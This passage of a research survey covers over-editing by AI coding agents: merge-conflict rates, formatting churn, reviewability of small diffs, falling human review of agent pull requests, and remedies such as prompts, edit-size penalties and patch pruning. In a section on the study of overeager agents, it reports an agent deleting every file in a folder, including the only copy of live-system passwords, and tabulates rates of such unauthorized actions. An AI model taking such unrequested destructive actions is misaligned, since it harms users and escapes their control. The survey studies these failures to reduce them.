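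| Median lines changed in the group | Share with a conflict |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.9% |
| 25 | nearly 30% |
| 46 to 185 | 32–33% |
| More than 185 | slightly lower |

The agents differed as well:

| Agent | Pull requests tested | Share with a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 16,954 | 15.2% |
| Cursor | 7,196 | 19.7% |
| Devin | 8,241 | 22.8% |
| Claude Code | 779 | 25.9% |
| OpenAI Codex | 73,856 | 31.8% |

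These figures fit the idea that larger edits cause more conflicts, but they can't establish it. A large pull request may wait longer for review, which gives colleagues more time to change the same lines. The agents also worked on different projects and tasks, so the gap between Copilot and Codex may have little to do with how either one edits. And line counts don't separate needless changes from necessary ones.

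Conflict rates by pull request size suggest that something besides length matters. If every changed line carried the same independent risk of conflict, a rate of 9.9% for two lines would mean a risk of about 5% per line. A 25-line pull request would then conflict 73% of the time, and a 100-line one almost always. The actual rate levels off at about a third. Changed lines tend to sit close together, and many are probably in files that nobody else is editing.

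The overall rate also excludes every merged pull request, because Git doesn't record conflicts resolved before a merge. The researchers started with 142,652 pull requests, about 15% of the agents' pull requests in the source data. They didn't compare these with pull requests by people, so the study can't show whether agents cause more conflicts than programmers do.

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, asked how often two agents' pull requests conflict with each other. In a set of 33,596, about 79% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same project. The researchers picked one such pair from each of 747 projects, so that a few very busy projects wouldn't dominate, and replayed the merges. They could test 716 pairs:

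| Pair | Conflicts | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent wrote both | 119 of 601 | 19.8% | 16.8–23.2% |
| Different agents | 48 of 115 | 41.7% | 33.1–50.9% |

The difference could come from the projects rather than from different agents working badly together. Only 122 of the 2,807 projects had pull requests by different agents open at once. Those projects may be busier or attract larger changes, and the researchers didn't adjust for either.

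They found that 57.6% of the conflicts in individual files involved changes to the same part of the file. Another 26.8% arose because one pull request changed a file that the other deleted, and 15.1% because both created a file with the same name. Smaller edits could prevent some of the conflicts over the same part of a file, but they would rarely help when two agents each write their own version of a new file. Preventing that requires a better division of the work.

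Neither study shows how many conflicts come from over-editing. Researchers could find out by removing the unnecessary changes from each patch and rerunning the merges.

Both studies also count only conflicts that Git can detect. If one agent adds a required input to a function and another adds a call without that input, Git may merge both changes without reporting a conflict, and the program then fails.

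### Preventing and containing formatting churn

The simplest remedy is for everyone to use one automatic formatter with the same settings. Then, when two people fix different lines, the rest of the file stays the same in both copies. The programmers who couldn't merge their copy of DFTB+ recommend this, and they suggest that the project's automatic checks test formatting first because that test is quick. A shared formatter works best if the files are already in the agreed style. If an agent runs it on an old file that isn't, the whole file gets restyled, so the agent should format only the lines it changed or not run the formatter on that file. Formatters also do little for ordinary prose, which rarely has one agreed style.

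When a file does need restyling, a team can put the formatting in a separate commit. The correction to the last stop then remains a one-line change that anyone can read, merge or undo. But the formatting commit still conflicts with every open pull request that touches the file. Teams can reduce these conflicts by reformatting when few pull requests are open, or by asking colleagues to run the same formatter on their own copies before they merge. Wikipedia's rule against cosmetic bot edits usually prevents bots from making a separate formatting edit.

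Separate commits also let a project repair its line history. The project can list its formatting commits in a file, and Git will skip them when it shows who last changed each line. A reader can then trace the volume setting back to its original explanation. This changes only the history view, so it doesn't help with merge conflicts. It also fails if the agent mixed formatting and a fix in one commit, because skipping that commit would hide the fix too.

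### Checking for newer versions before writing

An agent can avoid overwriting other people's edits if it records which version of a file it read and the harness checks that this version is still current before the agent saves. In *MPAC* (2026), two Claude agents worked on the same web application, and the coordinating program refused one agent's changes because the other had saved in the meantime. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) applies the idea to office files. Each proposed edit carries a fingerprint of the version it was based on and remains a proposal until it passes a check and is accepted.

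Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, check more than the file that the agent wants to change. Their system, STORM, refuses an edit if anyone has changed *any* file that the agent has read, and it sends back the current version. In principle, this would catch the press officer's new sentence even if she had put it in another document. The researchers tested STORM on a set of 16 Python libraries with missing code. The scores are the average share of tests passed in each library:

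| Model | One agent | Several agents in separate copies | Several agents with STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM did better than separate copies with all three models, but a single agent did better than STORM with two of them. When the researchers pooled the tests, which gives more weight to large libraries, STORM came first with all three. The version check may not be the only reason for STORM's results. Agents using STORM could also read one another's latest work, and they left comments in the code to explain their intentions. Those comments help other agents but add lines to a shared file.

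The main drawback of such a strict check is false alarms. Agents read widely, and most changes to what they have read don't affect their task. Lyu and colleagues built ten cases in which two agents were bound to interfere with each other. When an agent had to start over after each conflict, the pair used 1.83 times as many tokens as two agents working in turn, and took slightly longer. When the researchers instead told the agent what had changed and let it decide what to redo, the pair was 1.4 times as fast as agents working in turn, though agents misjudged the change in five of 100 trials.

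Checks can add much less overhead where conflicts are rarer. Khan found that one kind of version check added about 8% to the tokens used on one set of tasks. Redoing a short edit to a shared plan takes almost no work, so a strict check seems well worth having.

### Merging by syntax and working in separate copies

Some tools merge programs by comparing syntax trees instead of lines, so indentation doesn't count as a change, and two new functions added at the same place needn't conflict. But the tool then has to turn the merged tree back into text, and it may print the whole file in its own style, which creates more formatting changes.

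The merge tool Spork tries to preserve the original formatting. *Evaluation of Version Control Merge Tools* (2024) reports that it did well when two people had added different functions in the same place, but that it sometimes made needless formatting changes, left out the contents of functions or produced code that wouldn't compile. The paper also tested a simpler option, having Git ignore differences in spacing. That would resolve the conflict in the headset settings, but it seriously damaged YAML files, where indentation affects meaning.

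Giving each agent its own working copy prevents lost updates while the agents work, but conflicts then appear when someone combines the copies. By that point, each agent may have built a lot on its own assumptions. Liu and colleagues think this is why separate copies did badly in their tests.

*Aegis OS* (2026) notes that copying an agent's file back to the shared folder can overwrite what other agents saved in the meantime. Its system compares three versions: the one the agent started from, the current shared one and the agent's own. If two agents changed the same lines in incompatible ways, it saves nothing and reports the line numbers. Before saving, it also runs the project's checks on the combined version, which can catch a function that one agent renamed and another still calls by its old name. The museum's plan has no such checks, so a person would still have to notice that the new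 invitation date contradicts the press officer's sentence.

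## Do small changes make AI work easier to check?

Merge conflicts arise only when several people change the same file, but someone should check an agent's work even if nobody else is editing. The case for small changes as an aid to checking has three steps:

1. A smaller diff takes less time to read, so a reviewer is more likely to read all of it.
2. If the change has one stated purpose, the reviewer can ask whether each line serves it.
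3. A line that doesn't serve the purpose then stands out.

Suppose an agent has to correct the last stop in the museum's headset settings and also raises the volume by mistake. If it changes nothing else, the reviewer sees this:

```
-  volume = 6
+  volume = 9

-  last_stop = 42
+  last_stop = 24
```

A reviewer who knows the agent's task will probably ask about the new volume straight away. If the agent also re-indents the file, the diff marks all ten lines as deleted and inserted. The volume is then much easier to miss, because the reviewer already has a harmless explanation for each changed line. Many review tools can hide spacing changes, which would help here, but not if the agent had reworded the lines.

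There is good evidence that developers prefer to review smaller edits, but much less that they find a larger share of the faults in them.

### Less to read

Sadowski and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, studied nine million reviewed changes at Google. The median change was 24 lines long, and the median review took less than four hours from start to finish. Google's tools and habits may explain that speed as much as the size of the changes does. According to a summary by Farrag (2026) in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Bosu and colleagues (2015) found that the share of useful review comments at Microsoft fell as a change touched more files.

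Zhu and colleagues tested whether smaller edits are easier to review. They showed three developers, each with five to ten years of experience, 100 pairs of repairs and asked which repair in each pair was easier to review. Both repairs fixed the same damaged function and passed all its tests, and the developers didn't know which model had written each one or how it had scored. When a majority had a preference, it chose the repair with the lower excess distance in 94.8% of cases.

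The same developers also judged which repair was more faithful to the original code, and excess distance matched the majority in 96.9% of cases. Added cognitive complexity was a weaker guide to ease of review, matching the majority in 72.7% of cases. At least for these short functions, the amount of changed code seems to matter more to reviewers than the number of new branches and loops. All three developers gave the same answer on ease of review for 77 of the 100 pairs.

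This is strong evidence about what developers prefer, but not much evidence about whether they would catch faults. Every repair passed its tests, and the developers had to choose between repairs, not look for mistakes. Someone can like reading a short diff and still approve a wrong number in it. The developers were also acquaintances of the researchers, and the functions averaged only ten lines.

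In real projects, the size of a change is a poor guide to how much work its review will take. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the number of comments and the time to merge from what a reviewer can see when a pull request opens, including the number of lines and files changed. Their models explained only a modest part of either outcome. They point out that a large routine change may need little discussion, while a small one can raise a difficult design question. Neither outcome directly measures reading time, though. Time to merge, for example, includes any wait before someone opens the pull request, which can last a week.

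Bloomberg has tried keeping agents' pull requests small. *Pomona* (2026) describes an agent that tidies code a little at a time. The team merged 32 of the agent's 39 pull requests, but 26 of the 39 only fixed breaches of automated style rules, so the high merge rate may be due more to easy tasks than to small diffs. Some were larger than intended, and one touched 35 files. The team has since set the limit at 100 lines and added an automatic check that rejects anything longer. *Pomona* also calls for a better measure of review effort than size.

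### Comparing each line with one purpose

Even a short diff can serve several purposes, which researchers call a *tangled* change. In *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*, Herzig and Zeller (2013) found that up to 15% of the bug fixes in five open-source Java projects were tangled. They worried that researchers who count bugs from a project's history would wrongly attribute bugs to files that only the unrelated part of a fix touched. Reviewers face a similar problem when they have to work out which lines belong to the fix.

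*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) reports a controlled experiment in which 28 professional developers and graduate students reviewed changes that were either tangled or split by purpose. Those with the split changes reported fewer false problems, but they didn't find more defects, and they understood the reasons for the changes about as well as the other group. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that splitting a change helps reviewers find defects, though with so few participants it could have missed a modest effect.

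An agent that avoids over-editing gives the reviewer less to read, whereas splitting a tangled change leaves the total number of lines the same. The experiment didn't test the effect of leaving out needless edits.

The comparison also depends on an accurate statement of purpose, and agents often write their own pull request descriptions. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) studies descriptions that don't match the code, and notes that reviewers rely on pull request descriptions to learn the purpose and scope of a change.

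An accurate description can mislead too. If the agent describes its edit as "Correct last stop and adjust volume", both changed lines match the description, although nobody asked for a new volume. A reviewer should compare the diff with the original request as well as with the agent's summary. The person who made the request can do this easily, but a colleague may never have seen the request.

### Do reviewers find more faults in smaller changes?

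Reviewers missed many bugs long before agents wrote code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) summarizes two older studies. At Mozilla, Kononenko and colleagues found that 54% of reviews missed bugs in the approved changes. At Microsoft, Czerwonka and colleagues found that only 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect. Reviewers spend much of their discussion on how easy the code is to read and change, so a smaller diff could help them with more than finding bugs.

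The same summary cites a well-known result by Nagappan and Ball that relative code churn is a strong indicator of defect density. Churn is the number of lines that programmers add, change or delete, and *relative* churn divides it by a quantity such as the size of the component. Changing 200 lines therefore produces much higher relative churn in a 400-line component than in a 20,000-line one.

This result concerns how much code changes over time, though people sometimes use it to argue for small pull requests. Ten 20-line pull requests produce as much churn as one 200-line pull request, so the result better supports leaving out needless edits than splitting up necessary ones. Even that support is limited, because the result is only a correlation, and difficult code probably has both more changes and more defects.

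*Does Order Matter?* (2026) compares the size of pull requests, counted in files, with bugs that came to light later:

| Files changed | Share of pull requests with a later bug |
|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | over 60% |
| 10 | 35.1% |
| More than 20 | over 59% |

The top row does not have the lowest share, so smaller changes are not always safer. But the relationship is weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.095 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The groups also start at two files, which leaves out the single-file edits that matter most for the norm, and a two-file change can still be hundreds of lines long. Small pull requests may do badly because many of them patch code that was already fragile, or because reviewers look at them less carefully.

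Diff size seems to matter more when the reviewer is a language model. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models as reviewers on 150 samples and scored them with F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight. F1 was 15 times as high on small diffs as on large ones. This is the clearest link in these studies between diff size and how well reviewers find faults, although large diffs may also contain subtler faults. Small diffs wouldn't make these models good reviewers of everything. Their F1 on real pull requests was only 0.066, and they missed nearly all of some kinds of performance problem, such as a program that queries a database once for every item in a list when one query would do.

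Suggestions from an AI reviewer can make a patch longer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examines 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted suggestions from AI reviewers less often than suggestions from people, and the AI suggestions they adopted increased code size and complexity more, on average, than the human ones did.

None of this work directly tests whether the oversight argument holds for agents' edits. Researchers could test this by planting the same fault in a minimal patch and in an over-edited one, giving each version to a different group of developers, and recording how many find the fault and how long they take.

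### Who checks agents' pull requests

Small diffs help only if someone reads them. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) reports that a single person handled 88.7% of 25,264 pull requests by agents. In most cases, that person both reviewed the agent's code and changed it. (The paper puts this group at 78.9%, but its count of 19,488 works out to 77.1%, so the single-person total may be closer to 87%.) The data come from May to July 2025 and cover projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*.

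Raida told Help Net Security that projects merged pull requests at about the same rate whether one person reviewed them (81.2%) or several people handled them (80.3%). This doesn't show that one reviewer is enough, because single reviewers mostly dealt with new features and groups mostly with fixes, and the data don't cover bugs that appeared after the merge.

Often the only person who reads an agent's change is the one who requested it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that this was true of 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of people's pull requests had no independent reader. The person who made the request can usually spot a line that doesn't serve it, but may know little about the rest of the file. The museum's events manager would notice a new opening time in the Launch paragraph, but could easily approve a new invitation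 date without knowing that the press officer had already sent the invitations.

Reviewers also comment little on agents' pull requests. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on 1,501 of 6,819 accepted pull requests by agents, or 22%. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests received less discussion than people's, even per changed line, and that projects merged them several times faster. A lack of comments is weak evidence of neglect, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add.

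Studies disagree about whether oversight is getting better or worse. In the open-source projects that Agarwal and colleagues followed, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the share for pull requests written by people. The researchers warn that some of their results reverse under other reasonable methods. For example, agents' pull requests get either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether the developer who invoked the agent is counted as a reviewer or as the author.

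At one company, human review became less common. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output of merged pull requests with the help of AI. By April 2026, the firm was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

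| Share of pull requests with ... | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled. Splitting the work into smaller pull requests would have shortened each diff but lengthened the review queue. Leaving out needless edits would have shortened the diffs without adding to the queue, although He and colleagues didn't measure how much of the extra code was needless.

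The share of changes that the firm reversed didn't rise afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects and doesn't show whether the code will be hard to maintain.

Size doesn't account for all of the extra review work either. Among pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge and drew about 9% more comments from people. The labeled pull requests may have involved harder tasks, but a team that shortens its agents' diffs shouldn't expect them to pass review as quickly as diffs written by its members.

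### Patches that pass the tests but not review

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, checked whether tests catch every problem in agents' patches, which would make reading the diff unnecessary. In its *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects judged 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

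The maintainers also judged 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. They accepted only about 68% of these, so METR scores the models relative to that rate. A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection:

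- The patch didn't properly solve the problem.
- It touched unrelated code and broke something.
- The code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

Over-editing could contribute to the last two reasons. But METR sorted the rejections by reason, not by patch length, so its results don't show whether shorter patches did better.

METR's results show that human review catches problems that tests miss, even on small tasks. The developers' own patches in the sample changed about 17 lines on average. A short diff also doesn't guarantee a consistent verdict, since the maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their projects had once accepted. Most of those disagreements were probably minor, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the developers' patches as at least 80% of the way to being ready to merge.

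METR's test was harder for the agents than ordinary work. They had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas developers usually revise their patches after review. The maintainers also had to work without the projects' usual automatic checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so current models may do better.

### What a diff leaves out

A short diff can be dangerous. For example, a one-character edit can make customer records public. Reviewers may also scrutinize a short diff less than a larger one.

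A diff also doesn't show edits that the agent should have made but didn't. If the agent corrects only the launch date in the museum's plan, the volunteers' outdated arrival date won't appear in the diff. A reviewer will notice the problem only by opening the plan or remembering what else it says. Smaller diffs can make such omissions harder to notice because they show less of the surrounding file.

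Code reviewers sometimes look beyond the change itself. In one case Farrag describes, an agent changed the documentation for a data tool, and the reviewer recommended featuring a different function, which was already defined in a file that the pull request didn't change. Farrag searched 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests for names of existing code outside the change and found them in 6.5%. That is probably an underestimate, because the search missed many references. It also excludes reviewers who read other files but didn't comment on them.

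Such comments were more common in larger projects. The odds rose by a factor of 1.35 for each tenfold increase in the number of code files, enough to raise a rate of 6.5% to about 8.6%. Farrag found no reliable difference between agents' pull requests and people's. Reviewers have always needed to know the code around a change, even a small one.

*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a change that looks fine by itself. All of a program's database requests must go through one module. Someone asks an agent to speed up the product catalog, and it adds a cache of recent results, filled by querying the database directly. The diff has a new import and a query, the tests pass, and the catalog loads faster, so a reviewer who doesn't know the rule has no reason to object. Small changes like this can also add up to a large one that no reviewer has judged as a whole.

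The same paper warns about old code that looks pointless, such as a loop that does nothing except wait. An agent might delete it as a cleanup, and the tests might still pass, even though the delay was there to prevent a rare failure. The diff shows every deleted line but doesn't explain why the loop was there. The reviewer may find the reason in the file's line history, if whoever added the loop recorded it.

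## How can agents be made to edit less?

Users and developers can act on over-editing at four points. They can ask for a small edit, train the model to prefer one, have another model shorten the finished patch, or delete the parts that seem unneeded. (Formatters and version checks solve a different problem, since they don't remove surplus code.)

| Remedy | Who can use it | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
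| Instructions | Anyone who writes a request | A few words | The model still adds too much |
| Training | The model's developer | Computing time and many examples with known small repairs | The model gets worse at other tasks |
| Refinement | Whoever runs the agent | Another model's attempt at each patch | Some working patches break |
| Pruning | Whoever runs the agent | A model call, or a test run for each piece | It deletes code that no test covers |

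### Asking the model to keep the original

Zhu and colleagues added one clause to their repair request: "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The average excess distance, which compares the size of a repair with the size of the known small repair, fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 settings they tested. The share of tasks solved rose by 2.3 percentage points, to 83.7%, perhaps because a model that rewrites less has fewer chances to break something.

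The clause helped most where models had been adding the most. In a function of median length, GPT-5.5's excess fell from the equivalent of 44 extra tokens to about 19, which is still more than twice what Claude Opus 4.7 adds without the clause.

Stronger wording can do more. The researchers tried several instructions on one small model, Qwen3-14B:

| Added instruction | Tasks solved | Excess distance |
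|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The three-line limit produced the smallest edits, but it suits this benchmark unusually well because no known repair changes more than two lines. If the museum's plan mentioned the launch date in five places, the same limit would force the agent to leave some of them wrong. Asking for the smallest possible patch worked almost as well and is less likely to leave such errors.

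These instructions didn't make models miss the bug, whereas a similar instruction in grammar correction left more errors in place. One likely reason is that a model asked to repair code is told that something is wrong, while a model correcting an essay has to work out how many errors there are.

### Do instructions work in large codebases?

Luo and colleagues conclude that asking for minimal patches barely helps in real projects. They sorted 28 repair systems by whether their prompts asked for small changes, and compared the systems' successful patches with those of developers:

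| What the system's prompt says | Extra lines changed, relative to developers |
|---|---|
| Explicitly asks for minimal changes | 209% |
| Implies that changes should be small | 50% |
| Nothing about size | 191% |

This is much weaker evidence than the experiment on short functions, in which Zhu and colleagues gave the same models the same tasks and changed only one clause. The 28 systems differ in their models, tools and methods as well as their prompts, and some builders may have added an explicit instruction because their agent's patches were too long. In the table, a hint goes with far smaller patches than a direct order, which would be odd if wording were all that mattered. Luo and colleagues describe these results as associations.

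Patch size was also associated with other design choices. Systems that revised a patch over several rounds changed 406% more lines than developers, compared with 96% more for the others. Systems that selected code for the model by its structure, such as whole functions or classes, changed 73% more, while those that gave it the full codebase changed 221% more. Differences this large could make an instruction's effect hard to detect.

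An agent can keep all the original code and still add surplus test files and scripts. A request meant to reduce these additions would have to mention new files.

Another experiment by the same researchers shows that a prompt *can* shrink patches in large codebases. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make finished patches from four systems more concise. The patches became much shorter, but the number of solved tasks fell by 8% to 15%. In codebases of this size, the main difficulty may be getting a model to choose the right code to cut.

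A direct test would run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the instruction. Goel and colleagues planned to test preservation prompts on agents but didn't run that experiment.

### Stating the scope and asking before acting

Instructions can also limit what an agent does outside the file it was asked to change. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, call an action *overeager* if the request doesn't authorize it and it either changes something or reads sensitive data. In one scenario, a user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder with five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and one is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

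The researchers wrote two versions of the request for each of 76 scenarios. The versions were identical except that one included a block explaining what the user had authorized. Here is how often Claude Code took an overeager action with three different models:

| Model running in Claude Code | With the block | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

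The rise from 0% to 17.1% therefore comes from another company's model running in Anthropic's harness. Qu and colleagues regard the block as a problem for benchmarks because an agent that reads the boundaries doesn't have to infer them, but a user would include the block for that reason.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers chose these scenarios by hand. When they also varied features such as the style of the prompt and the number of distracting files, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. The rates in the small set also varied a lot between runs. Without the block, MiniMax-M2.7's rate was 21.1% in one run and 6.6% in another.

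The harness made a larger difference in the full set of 500 scenarios:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

OpenHands asks before continuing, and Qu and colleagues attribute its low rates to this. It also completed the most tasks, so its caution doesn't seem to have made it less useful. But the four products differ in other ways, including the instructions they give the model, and nobody tested any one product with and without the asking. The OpenHands figures also leave out runs that timed out, and the agent might have been waiting for an answer in some of them.

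The rates probably overstate what most users would see. The benchmark runs agents with their permission checks disabled, but someone who keeps Claude Code's approval prompts on could stop the deletion. A person also rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the automatic rules had flagged were false alarms, all from one type of scenario.

None of this shows that asking makes an agent's diffs smaller, because the benchmark counts unauthorized actions, not surplus lines. Asking is better suited to deletions and settings changes than to trivial edits such as renaming a variable.

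### Training with a penalty on edit size

A user has to repeat an instruction in every request, whereas training can change what the model does by default. Zhu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, the small model they trained with a penalty on edit size, 4,141 damaged programs and this reward:

```
r = 0.1 - e    if the repair passes the tests
r = -0.2       if it fails
```

Here e is the excess distance. A passing repair scores worse than a failed one when 0.1 − e is less than −0.2, which happens when e is above 0.3:

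| Repair | Excess distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, and is the same size as the known repair | 0 | 0.10 |
| Passes, with some surplus | 0.10 | 0 |
| Passes, with a large surplus | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Fails | – | −0.20 |
| Passes by replacing the loop with `return sum(items)` | 0.87 | −0.77 |

GPT-5.5's average excess was 0.30, so its average repair would get about the same reward as no repair. The reward is meant to train the model, not to measure how useful the code is. For each damaged program, the model writes 16 repairs, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. If some of the 16 are small and correct, they get higher rewards than both the failures and the rewrites.

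When every passing repair is large, training pushes the model toward failing. A designer could prevent this by lowering the score for failure to −0.9. Excess distance is always below 1, so every passing repair would then score higher than every failed one, but the penalty for a large edit would matter less by comparison. The reward also needs a known small repair for each program, which ordinary bug reports don't include.

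The researchers compared this reinforcement learning with three other ways of training the same model. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model imitates the known repairs. In a variant, it writes eight repairs of its own and then imitates the smallest ones that pass, up to three. In *preference optimization*, it learns to favor its smallest passing repair over its largest.

They tested each version on 20 kinds of fault that were absent from the training data, such as a `break` swapped for a `continue`. They also ran LiveCodeBench, a test of general programming, on which the untrained model scored 32.6%:

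| Training method | Familiar faults solved | Unseen faults solved | Excess distance on unseen faults | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Imitating its own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference optimization | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to reverse particular faults. Its edits to unseen faults look tiny, but edit size was measured only for repairs that passed, and more than half failed. The model's general programming score also fell by almost half. Reinforcement learning was the only method that made edits small without lowering that score.

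Reinforcement learning's lead is less clear in a second version of the experiment, in which every program had exactly one fault. Preference optimization had a smaller excess there (0.013, against 0.024 for reinforcement learning) but solved only 64.0% of the tasks, compared with 75.3%. The untrained model solved 74.5% with an excess of 0.089, so reinforcement learning cut the excess by almost three quarters without reducing the number of repairs.

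The training takes little compute for a model this small, about three hours on eight NVIDIA A100 chips for 100 training steps. A version that trained only a small set of added weights did nearly as well, which suggests that the training changed how the model tends to edit more than what it is able to do. The training also reduced the excess from 0.114 to 0.060 on real bugs in Java, a language absent from the training data. However, the model fixed only 7% of those bugs with or without the training, so that result is based on few repairs.

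PAFT and PRepair also train models to make smaller repairs. PAFT uses fine-tuning that favors preserving the original code, and PRepair uses a reward that depends on the edit. Goel and colleagues cite both as reducing over-editing in single functions. PRepair did less well when Luo and colleagues used it on whole projects, where it solved between 49 and 102 fewer tasks than the systems they compared it with. Its patches were shorter than those of three systems but slightly longer than those of Agentless, which were already compact. This result is weak evidence about the reward itself, because PRepair had to write each patch from scratch and was trained on short functions, while most of the other systems used much larger models. None of these studies trained a leading commercial model to edit less.

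### Shortening a finished patch

Luo and colleagues try to avoid this loss with RECAP, a system in which a strong agent solves the problem first. A smaller model, the *refiner*, then receives the bug report, the relevant code and the finished patch, and writes a shorter version. RECAP can work with agents whose underlying model only its developer can retrain.

The refiner is a copy of Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters. The researchers trained it in two stages:

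1. It imitated examples of a long patch turned into a short one. Some were pairs of correct solutions to the same exercise, and some were bug fixes separated from unrelated changes. For most of the rest, GPT-5.2 had padded a developer's patch or written a long one of its own. A few hundred examples needed no change, so that the refiner would also learn to leave a good patch alone.
2. It learned to prefer the developer's patch over its own attempts that were longer.

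The second stage was essential. After the first stage alone, the refiner's patches solved an average of 276 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, fewer than the 293 the same model solved with just a prompt. After both stages, the average was 332. As in the experiments on short functions, a model trained only by imitation learned to make small edits but not to recognize when a small edit was enough.

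The following table shows how many tasks the patches solved and how many more or fewer lines they changed than the developers' patches:

| Source of the patches | Original patch | Shortened by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a prompt | Shortened by the refiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 254 solved, +18% | 215, +1% | 258, −10% |
| SWE-agent | 333 solved, +691% | 303, +42% | 357, +25% |
| Moatless | 354 solved, +133% | 310, +22% | 350, +5% |
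| OpenHands | 359 solved, +127% | 330, +8% | 363, −3% |

The refiner shortened the patches more than the prompt did, and the patches still solved roughly as many tasks as before. It can rewrite code as well as delete it. In one case, it replaced four nearly identical checks with a single loop.

The totals, however, don't show how many patches refinement broke. Across the four systems, 93 of 1,300 working patches stopped working, about 7%, while 121 failing patches started to work. Luo and colleagues take the recovered patches as a sign that surplus edits can cause failures. That may be part of the explanation, but the refiner also had the bug report and the code, so it was making a second attempt at the problem. Someone who already has a working patch gains nothing from the recoveries and risks having the patch broken.

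Two safeguards reduce that risk. The researchers had a language model judge whether each patch was safe to shorten, which lowered the number of broken patches from 93 to 74. They also ran tests on each shortened patch and restored the original if it failed. With this check, no working patches broke, and each system solved 23 to 42 more tasks. But these were the benchmark's own tests, which also decide whether a task counts as solved. A project's existing tests would be a weaker safeguard, because they weren't written to check the new fix.

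Some of the reduction probably comes from dropping test files. SWE-agent's patches touched 38% more files than the developers' patches before refinement, and slightly fewer afterwards. Dropping test files makes a patch quicker to read, but it can leave more bugs undetected. When Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in patched code, the tests that agents had added caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the older tests in the same files.

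### Deleting the parts that aren't needed

Pruning is simpler because it only removes pieces of a patch. Goel and colleagues tried two methods on successful patches for SWE-bench Verified.

In a *self-audit*, researchers give the bug report and the full diff to the model that wrote the patch, or to a closely related one. The model must give a reason for each part of the change, and the researchers drop any part it can't justify.

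In *test-based pruning*, a program undoes one piece at a time and runs the agent's own tests along with the project's existing ones. If they all still pass, the piece stays out. The program never removes the last piece of code. The researchers then checked both methods against their stronger oracle, which also counts untested behavior as needed if the developer's version shares it:

| Result | Self-audit | Test-based pruning |
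|---|---|---|
| Patches checked | 6,345 | 2,495 |
| Pieces of code in them | 13,729 | 5,060 |
| Pieces removed | 1,238 | 863 |
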